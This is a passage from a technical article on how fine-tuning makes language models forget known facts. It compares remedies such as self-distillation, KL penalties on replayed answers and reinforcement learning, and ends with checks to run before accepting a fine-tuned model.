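Strengthening a weight penalty protects old facts mainly by preventing new learning. A much stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The method was also at a disadvantage because it needs data from the earlier task to find the important weights, and the pretraining data wasn't available. Kaplan and colleagues used a sample of the known training facts instead.

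The memory model described earlier suggests why these methods fall short. In that model, the size of the update for a new fact depends on the fact's own key and answer, not on how much its key overlaps with those of other facts. Learning where "Bergadena" is can therefore change the weights as much as learning where "Loc_fcfb46ee" is, yet do far more damage to the stored fact about Milan. An L2 penalty is the same for both updates. LoRA restricts the rank of an update, but in the memory model a single rank-one update can both write a fact and disturb others with overlapping keys.

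Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found similar evidence in a small image classifier that learned a new task with handwritten digits and forgot an old one with pictures of clothing. Three measures of how far the weights had moved each explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence between the classifier's outputs before and after it learned the new task, measured only on that task, explained 96%.

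### A test on ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data isn't a list of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies in the Alpaca test described earlier. That test used 15,000 examples and the smallest model. They kept the self-distillation settings unchanged and measured the quality of the model's responses with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares them with reference responses.

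| Training | Responses preferred | Held-out known facts at the end | Drop from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | Not applicable |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | 0.9 points |

Both remedies preserved more facts than ordinary training, but freezing somewhat reduced response quality. The two remedies differed by only two of the 229 known facts tested. That difference could be chance, as could differences of one or two points in response quality.

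Early stopping might have done as well on this data. Ordinary training reached its highest accuracy, 86.9%, after three passes, then fell to 80.3% after the fourth. The researchers used the fourth pass to compare response quality because it had the best validation scores, so a team that tracked only response quality would have stopped one pass too late, after accuracy had dropped.

### Matching the original model on other text

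Self-distillation as Kaplan and colleagues use it applies the penalty to the training examples. Recall-Anchored Distillation applies it to unrelated text instead. Chen and colleagues developed it for the medical fine-tuning described earlier, after which models often failed to produce trivia answers that they could still recognise. While the model learns from medical questions, it also reads 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and training penalises differences from the original model's next-token probabilities:

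$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M}\min\left(\text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, p^{\text{original}}_j),\, c\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution at position $j$, $\alpha$ is 1.5, and $c$ is 5. The cap $c$ stops a few unusual tokens from dominating. The passages need no labels, and the researchers removed any that contained questions or answers from two of the trivia tests. Because the model uses LoRA, switching off the added matrices restores the original model, so a second copy doesn't have to be kept in memory. Training took at most about 1.4 hours longer.

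The table shows the share of TriviaQA answers that exactly matched an accepted form. The fourth column is for models trained on the same Wikipedia passages with ordinary next-word prediction.

| Model | Original | Medical fine-tuning | With ordinary training on Wikipedia | With Recall-Anchored Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 44.0% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0% | 23.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
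| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.0% |

The method recovered about a third of the loss in Llama, a quarter in the smaller Qwen model and almost none in the larger one. It did better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where it raised the larger Qwen model's score from 49.0% to 58.1% and the smaller one's from 45.9% to 54.9%. Accuracy on medical questions stayed within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning.

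Ordinary training on the passages pushes the model toward each author's exact words, even where the original model gave other words higher probability. It may also encourage long continuations, which an exact-match test rejects. The distillation penalty, by contrast, has no effect until the model's probabilities start to differ from the original's. But encyclopedia text contains few short answers to direct questions, which may be why so much of the loss remained.

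### Replaying the model's own answers

InstructReplay applies the KL penalty to the kinds of instructions people actually give the model. Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions in mathematics, code, translation and other tasks, once each. During fine-tuning on new facts, half of each batch came from these saved answers, and the penalty, with a weight of 0.25, kept the model's probabilities on them close to the original's.

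The paper also tests the penalty on other text, and tests ordinary training on saved answers instead of the penalty. The table gives averages over three models and two subjects. "New facts" is the gain in correct answers about the taught material, and "general decline" is the average loss on five tests of general ability.

| Extra training | New facts, points | General decline, points | Change in MMLU, points |
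|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 | −0.4 |
| KL penalty on the new factual answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | +0.1 |
| KL penalty on text the model wrote without an instruction | 15.6 | 9.2 | −0.8 |
| Ordinary training on the instruction dataset's answers | 15.7 | 7.5 | −5.3 |
| Ordinary training on the model's own answers | 15.0 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 | −1.3 |

Shi and colleagues found that a penalty on the new factual answers did little to protect general ability, although a similar penalty worked well for Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan's group tested held-out facts in the same question format as the training data, while Shi's group tested different tasks. The penalty seems to protect mainly the kinds of prompt it is applied to. The two groups also used different teachers and penalty weights.

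The results also help explain why ordinary training on Wikipedia did so badly. Ordinary training on saved text worked almost as well as a KL penalty when the original model had written the text. If a token $Z$ is a random sample from the original distribution $q$, the gradient of the ordinary loss on the logits averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim q}\left[p - e_Z\right] = p - q$$

where $e_Z$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. This is exactly the gradient of $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Text by other writers pulls the model toward their distribution instead.

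InstructReplay helps more with lost habits than with lost facts. Scores on MMLU, the test that most directly measures stored knowledge, fell slightly further with it than without it, by up to 4.6 points in one case. The general tests also resembled the replayed instructions, and the experiments used models of around 4 billion parameters and only 300 training steps. LoRA alone roughly halved the decline on the general tests, to 13.7 points, but reduced the gain in new facts to 5.1 points.

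### Why training on the model's own outputs forgets less

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by a larger model. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. The supervised runs used a high learning rate. In a separate test of training on the model's own saved answers, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned the task less well.

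Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method has to move the model. Suppose a model gives three acceptable answers to a question probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and gives wrong answers the remaining 0.50. Reinforcement learning that rewards every acceptable answer can double their probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the third answer might raise that answer's probability to 1. Both models are then always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.69 nats for the first and 3.00 for the second. They prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model with the smallest such divergence.

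The benefit comes from the data more than from the algorithm. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of the tests by Chen, Razin and colleagues. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the image classifier on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on language models can come close to reinforcement learning's result if the model writes new answers before each pass and trains on the correct ones, but training on answers collected only once, from the original model, wasn't enough.

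However, reinforcement learning is of little use for teaching unfamiliar facts, because a model that never produces "Mentone" is never rewarded for it. To teach such facts, Fu and colleagues edit the model's own answers and train on those. If the model writes "I think the author was Charlotte Brontë" about *Pride and Prejudice*, they replace only the name with "Jane Austen" and apply the loss only to the name. After this training, accuracy on held-out trivia questions was 67.9%, slightly above the original model's and 13 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also learned 96.6% of the training answers, compared with 87.4% under ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison covers only one 7-billion-parameter model. In a separate test with three successive updates, held-out accuracy was slightly below the original model's after each update.

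### Old errors and wrong labels

A penalty for moving away from the model's old distribution preserves old mistakes as well as old knowledge. The table applies the self-distillation formula to four cases and gives the final probability of the true answer in each.

| Training data | Teacher | No penalty | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact, 40% of targets randomly wrong | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
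| Known fact, every target gives the same false answer | 0.98 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Correction of a mistake the teacher gives 0.98 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Unfamiliar fact, 99 equally likely rivals | 0.01 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

With random errors, the penalty preserves some of the confidence that the model would otherwise lose. With a consistent falsehood and $\lambda = 1$, the false answer is still slightly more probable than the true one, at 0.51 against 0.49. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 keeps the true answer more probable, but it also preserves the teacher's mistake in the third case. Entropy weighting has the same weakness. The unfamiliar fact remains the greedy answer even at a probability of 0.26, because no other answer has more than 0.01.

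Training on the model's own outputs doesn't correct wrong labels either. The method of Fu and colleagues would insert a wrong reference answer as precisely as a right one. Reinforcement learning with wrong labels would rarely reward "Lima" as the capital of France, because the model rarely produces it, but could easily reinforce "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. These are predictions, since none of the experiments deliberately added wrong labels. A team still has to correct or remove false targets before using any of these methods.

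### Checks before accepting a fine-tuned model

A team should decide before training how large a loss it will accept. The final test should use different facts from those that guided the choice of $\lambda$ or the stopping point, and enough of them to measure the loss precisely. If 3% of answers become wrong and 1% become right, the 95% interval around the 2-point net loss is about ±2.6 points with 229 facts and ±1.2 points with 1,000.

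- **Held-out known facts:** Compare answer probabilities and margins with those of the original model and a clean control run, over several seeds. Include MaybeKnown facts, which seem more vulnerable.
- **New learning:** Check that the model has learned what it was supposed to learn. A model can keep its old facts simply because training hardly changed it.
- **False claims:** Ask directly about any falsehoods found in the data, then ask again in yes-or-no form and about related facts.
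- **Written answers:** Read full responses and compare their length with the original model's. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, failures were rarest when a response was within 25% of the original's length. A multiple-choice score can't reveal this kind of damage.
- **Confidence thresholds:** If a program uses the model's confidence to decide when to answer, test again how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Retrain any add-on that judges confidence.
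- **KL divergence on the new task:** Compare it with the clean control run as an early warning, since this needs no old data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models, but Chen, Razin and colleagues found that the relationship doesn't always hold, so a low value isn't enough to accept a model.

If the model fails on known facts, the tests for hidden knowledge show whether a better prompt might recover them. If it fails because of false claims, the team should re-examine the fine-tuning data, since a stronger penalty on changes to the model would also preserve its old mistakes.
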